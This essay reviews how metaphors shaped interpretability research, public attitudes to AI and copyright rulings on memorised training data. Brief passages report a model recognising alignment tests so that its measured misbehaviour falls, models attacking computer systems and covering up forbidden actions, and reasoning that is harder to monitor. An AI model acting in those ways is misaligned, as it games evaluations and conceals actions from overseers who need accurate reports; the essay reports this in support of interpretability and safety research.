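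But researchers can write a justification after choosing a method. Alain and Bengio published work on linear probes in 2017, five years before the phrase caught on. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning showed that a linear probe could recover distances in a sentence's grammatical tree. They kept the probe linear to stop it from learning to parse sentences by itself. The phrase can't have led these researchers to linear probes, though it may have discouraged later researchers from trying anything else.

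### Why many researchers left neurons

SAEs are a better test of whether metaphors guided what researchers looked for, because SAEs take a lot of compute to train. Neurons, as Shone and Dunlap point out, need no additional training or labels. If researchers had only wanted the option that needed the fewest resources, they would have stayed with neurons.

Elhage and colleagues published their picture of superposition in 2022, before Anthropic's 2023 study of 512 neurons. They had also considered training models without superposition, so recovering hidden features from a finished model was not the only option.

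Cammarata, who took part in the early work, recalls that researchers began by studying the network itself, meaning its neurons and how they connect. Then they found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, and they could make little sense of InceptionV1's last layer. Superposition offered an explanation, which Cammarata compares to a knot. If a network folds unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, researchers can learn little from its neurons until they unfold it. In practice, that meant studying an SAE or something similar instead of the network itself.

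In this account, the picture of a tangled network determined what unit researchers studied and what tool they used. It may also have affected what they accepted as evidence. Cammarata and Olah published only one circuit that seemed to show superposition, and Cammarata never saw another. A 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on contained a different explanation, in which a neuron grows related offshoots as a tree grows branches, but it was in a subsection that people forgot.

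Faulty tools could make a network look more tangled than it was. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that "boat" came next, but the labelling tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. A researcher who expected networks to be tangled would have had little reason to suspect the tool.

Cammarata wrote this account while arguing for a return to neurons, and it also gives evidence a large role. Researchers saw the puzzling neurons first, then proposed superposition to explain them. Shone and Dunlap add that representations seemed to change from layer to layer and that facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Both observations would have discouraged people from studying neurons even if nobody had proposed superposition.

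Some researchers studied neurons throughout. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues list neuron research from 2021 to 2026, including Geva's papers, a 2024 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, and work by Arora and Wu. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, published automatically generated descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. Belinkov (2025) reported in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* that just a few neurons control a model's arithmetic.

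These researchers are the closest thing to a comparison group. They could study similar models and kept getting results from neurons, so the move to SAEs was not technically necessary. But their work also shows that the picture of a tangled network influenced only some laboratories.

The best evidence that the dictionary metaphor affected what counted as progress comes from Google DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for a readable representation of any activation. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team judged SAEs mainly by how closely they copied activations and how few items they used. Those measures suit compiling a dictionary, but nobody knew how good a copy had to be. The team now thinks it would have learned faster from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from SAE items would cope better with unfamiliar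 data, but this was mostly false. Results like these changed the team's mind before Cammarata offered a different metaphor.

### Rewriting records and highlighting words

The memory metaphor also came before the methods it inspired. Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories in 2020, and the main methods for editing facts in a model appeared over the next two years. If a layer stores a fact as a record, the obvious way to change the fact is to rewrite the record.

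Meng and colleagues could instead have edited the attention layers, which their tracing had also picked out. The metaphor may explain why they didn't, but convenience may too, because a short formula is enough to make one MLP matrix give a new output.

Researchers became more doubtful when Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would work, and when edited models failed questions about a fact's consequences. But researchers still draw methods from the metaphor. Belinkov's team translates neurons into scores for words, lowers the scores of sensitive words, and translates the result back into the model. The team reads a neuron's output weights much as Geva and colleagues did.

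Heat maps are weaker evidence that metaphors steered research. A network computes its attention weights on every run, so colouring words by weight takes almost no extra work, and the highlighted words often look sensible. Heat maps could have spread for those reasons alone.

The name "attention" may explain why people took the weights as reasons for a decision. With one more pass through the network, researchers could already measure how sensitive a prediction was to each word. If the designers had called the weights "mixing proportions", researchers might have asked for more evidence before using them to explain medical predictions, though nobody can test that now. Experiments in 2019 changed many researchers' minds. Researchers using the routing metaphor then looked at what heads copy, but often took for granted where the heads read from.

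| | Directions | Key-value memory | Attention as focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of study | A direction or learned feature | A stored association | A word and its weight |
| Tools | Probes, steering vectors, SAEs | Edits to MLP weights | Heat maps |
| What counted as evidence | A close copy made from a few readable items | An edit that changes the answer | Highlighted words that make sense |
| What would count as a solution | A full list of the model's features | One fact changed and nothing else | A visible reason for each decision |
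| What researchers tried less | Neurons and non-linear methods | Edits to attention | What heads copy and why they read where they do |

### Comparing models with people

Researchers often compare models with people without noticing that they are doing so. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) measured how common this is in the abstracts of research papers. They took sentences about a "system", "network" or "model", hid the term, and used a language model called RoBERTa to estimate which pronouns would fit in its place:

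score = log ( *P*(he or she) / *P*(it) )

Suppose RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.3 and "it" a probability of 0.1. The ratio is 3, so the score is positive and the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if it contains at least one such sentence.

Among nearly 159,000 computer science papers, the share whose abstracts used anthropomorphic language rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, the share rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language processing, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems were among the subfields with the highest rates, while syntax and semantics were among those with the lowest.

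Some of the rise could come from researchers mentioning models more often, because an abstract with more sentences about models has more chances to be counted. The score also measures wording, which may have no effect on what researchers do.

Ibrahim and Cheng identify five assumptions that connect wording with research choices. One is that models should be tested in the ways people are, for example with standardised exams. Another is that human-like methods are best for training, and their first example is splitting text into words and parts of words. They argue that this feels natural to people, although models that read raw bytes may handle misspellings better. The example is not very convincing, because the most common way of choosing these pieces comes from data compression. Splitting text this way also shortens the model's input, so processing it takes less computation.

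Their example of step-by-step reasoning is stronger. Asking a model to write out its steps improves its answers, so the model seems to reason as a person does. But Ibrahim and Cheng cite research in which examples made of random tokens helped just as much. Hao and colleagues had a model feed its final activations back into itself instead of turning them into words. Researchers who thought of reasoning as something people do in language would have been slower to try this.

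They also have good reason to prefer words, since people can read them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and worries that this will make misbehaviour harder to catch.

Ibrahim and Cheng don't want researchers to give up human comparisons, which they credit with helping to produce advances such as instruction tuning. They show that neglected alternatives exist, but not that the comparisons caused the neglect.

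### How strong is the case for steering?

There is good evidence that the picture of tangled directions steered some leading laboratories towards SAEs. Studying neurons would have taken fewer resources, and researchers who took part say they chose their methods and measures because of what they expected to find. Anthropic's prestige probably helped too, since it published both the theory and one of the first major studies using the method.

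There is reasonable evidence that the memory metaphor affected where researchers edited models. It is only plausible that metaphors led researchers to probes, heat maps and human-like training methods, because ease of use or good results would explain the same choices. If the direction metaphor is roughly true, that would explain why probes and steering vectors often work, but not why so many papers assumed linearity without testing it.

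The recent return to neurons shows how quickly a new picture can attract interest. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history. The researcher said this weeks before Goodfire published its detailed measurements. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

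Other researchers were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda said it did not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken the claims too far.

### Choosing the problem before the picture

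Researchers can reduce a metaphor's influence by starting with a problem and choosing which tools to keep based on results. Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme does this with "proxy tasks", measurable tasks chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

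Researchers in the programme also choose tools by a rule that Google DeepMind calls "method minimalism". They begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and design something more complicated only if these fail. Under this rule, an SAE would have to beat a linear probe on a real task before anyone spent a year improving it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year has turned to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. His reasons are mostly practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led them to do so.

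One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that this way of choosing research discourages major discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The programme leaves room for curiosity, but it recommends a time limit on exploration and a proxy task to check the results.

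Researchers who choose the problem first still use the older metaphors. Linear probes and steering vectors both treat a concept as a direction, and they are now among the simple methods researchers try first. Comparing new methods with these will show whether a more complicated tool does better, but researchers have to think of a non-linear alternative before they can test it.

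## Does a metaphor change what people think should be done?

Psychologists can test a metaphor's influence by giving people different metaphors at random and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments are about political issues such as crime, and only a few are about AI.

People who worry about AI metaphors may be claiming that a metaphor reveals what someone already thinks, that it changes what they think, or that it changes what officials decide. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

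### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version began "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and later had crime "lurking" in every neighbourhood. In the other, crime was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The crime figures were the same in both. The students then wrote what the city should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring more police, and social reform, such as improving schools.

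Among students who read about a beast, 74% chose enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, 3% named the metaphor and the vast majority named the statistics. Four smaller experiments with online participants varied the method. The table shows the share of answers that favoured enforcement.

| Metaphor and task | Beast | Virus |
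|---|---|---|
| Repeated metaphor; people proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence; people proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but people first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence; people chose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence; people chose an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

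Merely thinking about beasts or viruses had no effect, so the word seems to matter only when it describes crime. The metaphor also had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that a metaphor works by shaping how people read what follows. But this conclusion rests on comparing two separate experiments with fewer than 200 people each. None of the experiments directly compared the metaphors with a plain description, so we can't tell whether "beast" pushed people towards enforcement or "virus" pushed them away from it.

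### A replication and a disputed answer

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with the one-word version and added a group who read "Crime is a problem". They noticed that the rest of the report contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could describe either an animal attack or an infection, so they wrote a second version without those phrases. Participants ranked five measures, a task that Thibodeau and Boroditsky had introduced in a 2013 study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*.

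The metaphors had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 people, 53% of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem". Removing the other metaphors made no difference. In two experiments, people ranked the measures before and after reading, and they moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues thought simply reading about crime had this effect. However, the first ranking was about large cities in general and the second about one city with fast-rising crime, which might explain some of the shift.

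In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the result depended on one of the five measures, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. In 2011, people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), so both teams counted it as enforcement. In 2014, a new group rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified it as reform and combined data from Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. With this change, 34.0% of people who read "beast" put enforcement first, compared with 29.6% of those who read "virus". Under the old classification, "virus" appeared to make people more inclined towards enforcement in the same data.

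A result is weak evidence if it reverses when researchers reclassify one answer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a better test that left out the disputed answer, asking 521 people to choose between more police patrols and education reform. Of those who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". This is evidence of a real effect, but one less than half as large as in 2011. The 2011 paper also reported that a metaphor could shift opinions by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the two-choice test, that gap was 22 percentage points, almost three times the effect of the metaphor.

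They also objected to using "Crime is a problem" as a neutral comparison. A sentence without a metaphor may also be less vivid or make crime seem less serious, and either difference could change people's answers. This objection applies to most studies that compare a metaphor with plain wording.

A German experiment did little to settle the question. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) found the expected difference among 115 people, nearly all students. But they used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and left out the 26% of answers that gave equal weight to enforcement and reform. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

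### The average effect

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. All of them compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical message about politics, so the 2011 crime experiments did not qualify. To put the results on one scale, they used a measure called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

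The overall effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people's answers vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would turn a 50–50 split into about 54–46. That could decide a close referendum, but it would make little difference to most individuals.

The average combines two kinds of study. In the first, researchers changed metaphorical words, for example by describing the euro crisis in the language of war. The effect was only 0.04, enough to turn a 50–50 split into roughly 52–48. In the second, the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, as when a news story treats an election as a contest of military strategy, and the effect was 0.22. However, a story about campaign strategy also contains different information from a story about policies, so the larger effect may not come from the metaphor alone.

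The true effects could be smaller still. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations and other publications, although this difference could be due to chance. But experiments may use milder metaphors than politicians do. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors studied in political texts were typically more negative and extreme than those used in experiments.

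*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) found an average correlation of only 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes. Some metaphors may work much better, since the correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single new metaphor early on for a familiar subject. "Black box" and "brain" are not new, so the average of 0.07 is probably a better guide to their effect.

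In *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination*, metaphorical wording affected people's ratings of how understandable an argument was but not how much they agreed with it.

### What people call AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers. Software and then the researchers sorted most of these into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

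The metaphors were related to how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. People who compared it to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. But the relationship was weak. Age, gender, race, the date of the survey and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to use it. The 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3% and 2%, respectively.

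Scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI sound explained a further 6% of the variation in trust in AI and 5% of the variation in willingness to use it. Cheng and colleagues scored human-likeness with the pronoun-based method that Ibrahim and Cheng applied to research abstracts. For warmth and competence, they used a language model to compare each answer with lists of words. This gave some odd results, such as positive warmth scores for "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" and a negative one for "Like an imaginary friend". Such errors probably average out in part over thousands of answers, but they make the scores a rough measure of what people meant.

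The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34% over the period. People compared AI more often to a teacher or a friend and less often to a computer or a search engine. Chatbots were also becoming more common and more capable, so people may have been describing new experiences rather than adopting a metaphor that changed their views.

This study supports the claim that metaphors reveal attitudes, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that metaphors change attitudes. Someone who thinks AI companies steal from artists has a reason both to distrust AI and to call it a thief, and would probably distrust it just as much without the word. Participants also gave a metaphor before they answered questions about trust, so choosing one may have affected those answers.

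### Human-like wording and open warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 815 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of one version.

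The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. To analyse the answers, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data:

Bayes factor = *P*(data if the wording matters) / *P*(data if it does not)

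A value well above 1 supports an effect, and a value well below 1 supports no effect. This is useful when there may be no effect to find, because an ordinary significance test can't distinguish good evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, they found weak evidence of an effect on one measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

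To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, a separate group of 97 people read articles that openly warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the survey questions about testing differed before and after, which may account for part of that change. Even these articles did not clearly change the group's views on whether people could lose control of AI.

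The warnings may also have affected people's language, since participants used more human-like terms to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot after reading them than before. The evidence is weak (a Bayes factor of 2.7), but it suggests that a change of opinion could lead to a change of metaphor rather than the other way round.

Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Inie and colleagues and by Dorsch and Deroy, in which human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products. These findings are good evidence against a large immediate effect of human-like wording, but they do not rule out a small effect or one that builds up over years of reading the news. They are also weak evidence about other metaphors, because calling a model a thief, unlike saying that it "thinks", accuses its maker of wrongdoing.

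Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues asked people whether they wanted AI regulated. To test whether metaphors affect views on regulation, researchers would have to give people the same facts with different metaphors and then ask about specific rules, such as a licence for training large models. The dispute over neighbourhood watch shows that they would also have to find out first which rules people associate with each metaphor. "Black box", for instance, could suggest either banning some uses of AI or spending more on interpretability.

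FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) already advises advocates on which metaphors to use to build public understanding of AI. It also recommends explanations, issues and values for the same purpose.

### From readers to officials

The claim that metaphors change official decisions has the least support. Brugman and colleagues combined 91 studies, none of which measured actual political behaviour, even by ordinary citizens. Ten measured what people intended to do, such as whether they would vote, and the average effect was not significant. The participants in the crime and AI experiments were students and members of the public.

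Legislators, judges and regulators have more time than participants in an experiment, and they have advisers. They also hear from people who prefer other metaphors, and judges usually have to give reasons for their decisions. All this could weaken the effect of a single word. But an official may also use the same metaphor for years, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes can't measure the effect of that.

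Case histories are hard to interpret. Thibodeau and Boroditsky retell one from the criminologist George Kelling, in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police kept information secret to set traps for him. Kelling thought the metaphor of police work as a hunt had led officers to neglect their duty to warn the community. He may be right, but the police may have kept the information secret because they thought publicity would help the suspect escape.

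Studies of legal texts have the same weakness. The Institute for Law & AI lists comparisons available to lawmakers, but the list doesn't show which ones changed a decision. *Human like or a tool?* (Reed, 2025) proposes to compare the metaphors in the EU's AI Act with those in the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and to explore how they shape each law's approach to accountability and liability. Even if this comparison showed that lawmakers who call AI a tool also tend to hold its users responsible, it wouldn't show that the metaphor influenced them, because lawmakers who had already decided to hold users responsible would have good reason to call AI a tool.

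## Does a trained model contain copies of its training data?

Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, so copyright rulings can show how officials use metaphors in their arguments. Copyright owners control the copying of their work. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, a company makes another copy whenever it puts the model on a new server or lets someone download it. Otherwise, the owner can object only to copying during training and to what the model outputs.

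Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. They write that courts and litigants paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when the German and English rulings came out.

In its case against OpenAI, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, argued that a chatbot repeating memorised text works like a database. OpenAI replied that its models don't store specific training data and only reflect relationships and patterns learned from the whole training set.

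A third metaphor comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay. A JPEG file takes up little space because it discards detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang gave the example of a photocopier that compressed scans by storing similar-looking patches only once. When it copied a floor plan, it labelled three rooms of different sizes with the same area. He thought chatbots' false statements were errors of this kind.

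### Prediction as compression

The compression metaphor has a solid literal part. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the probability that it will continue a prompt with a particular 50-token passage is the product of 50 such numbers:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each *p* is the probability of the correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens so far. Software can use these probabilities to compress the passage losslessly to about −log₂ *P* bits. In the table, every token in the passage has the same probability.

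| Probability of each token | Probability of the passage | Average number of tries to get it | Bits needed to store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,100 trillion | 1,100 trillion | 50 |

With no model at all, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the same passage would take about 850 bits.

In this comparison, though, the model is the compression software, not the compressed file, and you would need both to recover most texts. But when a model gives every token of a short passage a probability of 99%, the compressed file is less than one bit, because the software already contains nearly all the information needed to rebuild the passage.

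### Some books and not others

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports probabilities like these for books in the Books3 dataset, using 13 models whose weights are public. Lemley, Cooper and colleagues gave each model a short passage from a book and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 tokens exactly.

The results varied widely by model and book. Passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel each had at least an even chance of being reproduced exactly by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The figure was 4.4% for an earlier Meta model of about the same size. It was 0.13% for Llama 3.1 70B on *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta.

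Repetition probably explains much of the difference between books. According to the facts set out in the German judgment, a model may reproduce a text because it appeared on many websites and so occurred many times in the training data. Far more websites quote Harry Potter than *Sandman Slim*.

If the passage is long and unusual enough that nobody could guess it, the information in the 50 tokens that follow the prompt must come from the weights. This is true even though the researchers needed the book to write the prompt, because the prompt doesn't contain those tokens.

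Commercial chatbots can also reproduce long passages from books. Monitor's *Kriza pomnjenja umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian version of an article by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale extracted such passages from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass its safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. The rest of the book may still be in the weights when a model refuses, so extraction gives a minimum for how much the model has memorised.

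There is also a limit to how much a model can memorise. In 2025, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount the models memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

If that figure holds for much larger models, which nobody has shown, Llama 3.1 70B can memorise about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.017 bits of capacity per token. Good compression stores English text in a few bits per token. At three bits per token, the model could hold only about 0.6% of its training text word for word, even if it used its weights for nothing else.

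So the model can't store everything it was trained on, but the same arithmetic shows that it has room for some of it. At three bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the model's capacity, so all of Harry Potter would easily fit.

Comparing a language model to a blurry JPEG is also misleading here, because JPEG software blurs a whole picture to a similar degree, whereas a language model keeps some texts almost perfectly and little of the wording of most others.

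### Nine songs in Munich

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided GEMA's case against OpenAI (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data of the two models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

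GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics, chorus or first verse were. The chatbot produced altered versions of the lyrics without searching the web. GEMA blamed the alterations on the randomness that OpenAI adds when its software picks each token, and said the lyrics were complete and unchanged in the model.

OpenAI disputed this evidence, arguing that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and by setting up some of the chatbots as "experts in song lyrics". It pointed out that the answers were inconsistent and that almost none were word for word. It also argued that the probabilities GEMA relied on don't exist in the model, because they arise only when the model processes a user's input.

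That last argument is right that the probabilities are activations and that the stored model consists only of weights. But the weights and the prompt together determine the probabilities, and a question that names a song contains very little of its text. When the model answers with a verse, the words must come mainly from the weights.

The judges held that comparing the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt was enough to establish memorisation. Under German law, a reproduction must be physically fixed and must allow the work to be perceived, even if only indirectly, and the judges found that both conditions were met. They did not require GEMA to identify a separate record of each song, because a work broken up into parameters is still fixed if those parameters are in the model. According to the law firm CMS, it made no difference that the lyrics existed only as probability values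 spread across many parameters.

OpenAI had also relied on an exception in European law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The court accepted that this exception covers copying to prepare the training data but not the training of the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

Conventus Law's *Germany* reports that the judges compared the model with an MP3, a compressed music file. The comparison is useful in one respect. An MP3 contains nothing that looks like a sound wave, has lost some of the original, and can't be heard without software, yet people still consider it a copy of the song.

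The MP3 comparison hides other differences. An MP3 file holds one recording and plays the same way every time, whereas a language model's weights are shared across millions of texts, and its output depends on the prompt and partly on chance. The judges may not have needed the metaphor, because European law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", which is broad enough to cover parameters.

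In July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges again used the comparison with MP3 files, and added JPEGs. According to Conventus Law, they reasoned that if an output reproduced a melody, and neither chance nor steering (prompts that push the model towards a particular result) explained it, the melody could only have come from the model. Suno complained that GEMA had provoked the outputs, but the judges held that repeating an identical prompt isn't steering, because the input and the probabilities stay the same.

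The number of attempts affects what a matching output shows. Someone who runs a prompt 200 times and keeps the best result has shown that the model holds a great deal of information about the song, but not that an ordinary user would ever hear it. The judges considered one matching output per work to be enough.

### Photographs in London

On November 4, 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* in the High Court in London. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Its most obvious complaint was that Stability had copied photographs to train the model. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, in Press Gazette).

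Getty was left with a claim about importing the finished model. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the claim depended on whether making the weights would have infringed Getty's copyright if Stability had made them in the UK. Getty argued that it would have, because training involved copying photographs, and that the model was therefore an "infringing copy" as soon as it existed.

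The judge accepted that an "article" in the statute could be something intangible, such as a model. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy or contain one, and that Stable Diffusion's weights did not meet this test. She called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). She considered it irrelevant that Stability had copied photographs during training.

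She also considered an older case in which a judge had treated a games console's memory chip as an infringing copy for the short time it held a game. The comparison didn't help Getty, because the chip had once contained a copy, whereas she found that the weights never had.

Her description of the weights treats the model as a learner and assumes that a pattern can't also be a copy. But the exact order of the words in a song is a pattern, and a model that learns it well enough can reproduce the lyrics. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on the 350,000 images that occurred most often in its training data, generating 500 pictures from each image's caption. They recovered 109 near-copies, about 0.03% of the images most likely to be memorised. "Stores no copies" is therefore a good description for nearly all the training images, but not for every one.

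Getty argued that Stability's model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it, whether or not the model stored any photographs or anyone could extract one from it.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (text) | Stable Diffusion (images) |
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Basis of the claim | The chatbot gave out the lyrics when asked | The company copied photographs during training |
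| Legal test | Is the work fixed in the model, and can it be made perceptible? | Is the imported model an article that is or contains a copy? |
| Comparison | An MP3 file (accepted) | A memory chip holding a game (rejected) |
| Result | The model contains copies of the lyrics | The model is not an infringing copy |

The rulings describe models in conflicting ways, but both results could be correct because the judges answered different questions about different evidence. A language model can contain nine famous songs even if an image model contains none of the photographs in a particular lawsuit.

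### Unfinished cases

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending. The German law professor Förster (2026) reports that legal scholars disagree about the first ruling. Hofmann finds the core of the court's view of memorisation convincing, while Peukert objects that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work.

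In December 2025, Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty now argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy, in which case it would not matter whether the weights contain copies. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for Germany and 26 other countries, but its first case on generative AI may not. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, published by an adviser to the court on November 3, 2026, recommends that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and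 Szpunar did not regard training as an "online use" of them.

Szpunar still discusses training, and thinks it involves reproducing protected works. He considers the trained model separately, and warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. His main advice is about a different kind of copying, which happens when a chatbot fetches articles from the web while answering a question. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November.

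American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy. Lemley and Cooper explain that judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is a "derivative work" of everything in its training data. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded more narrowly that copying a model's weights may infringe copyright if the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression from the work in question.

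### Are the files in the computer?

The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann make the fullest argument that memorised works are in the model. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), they define a piece of training data as memorised if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it.

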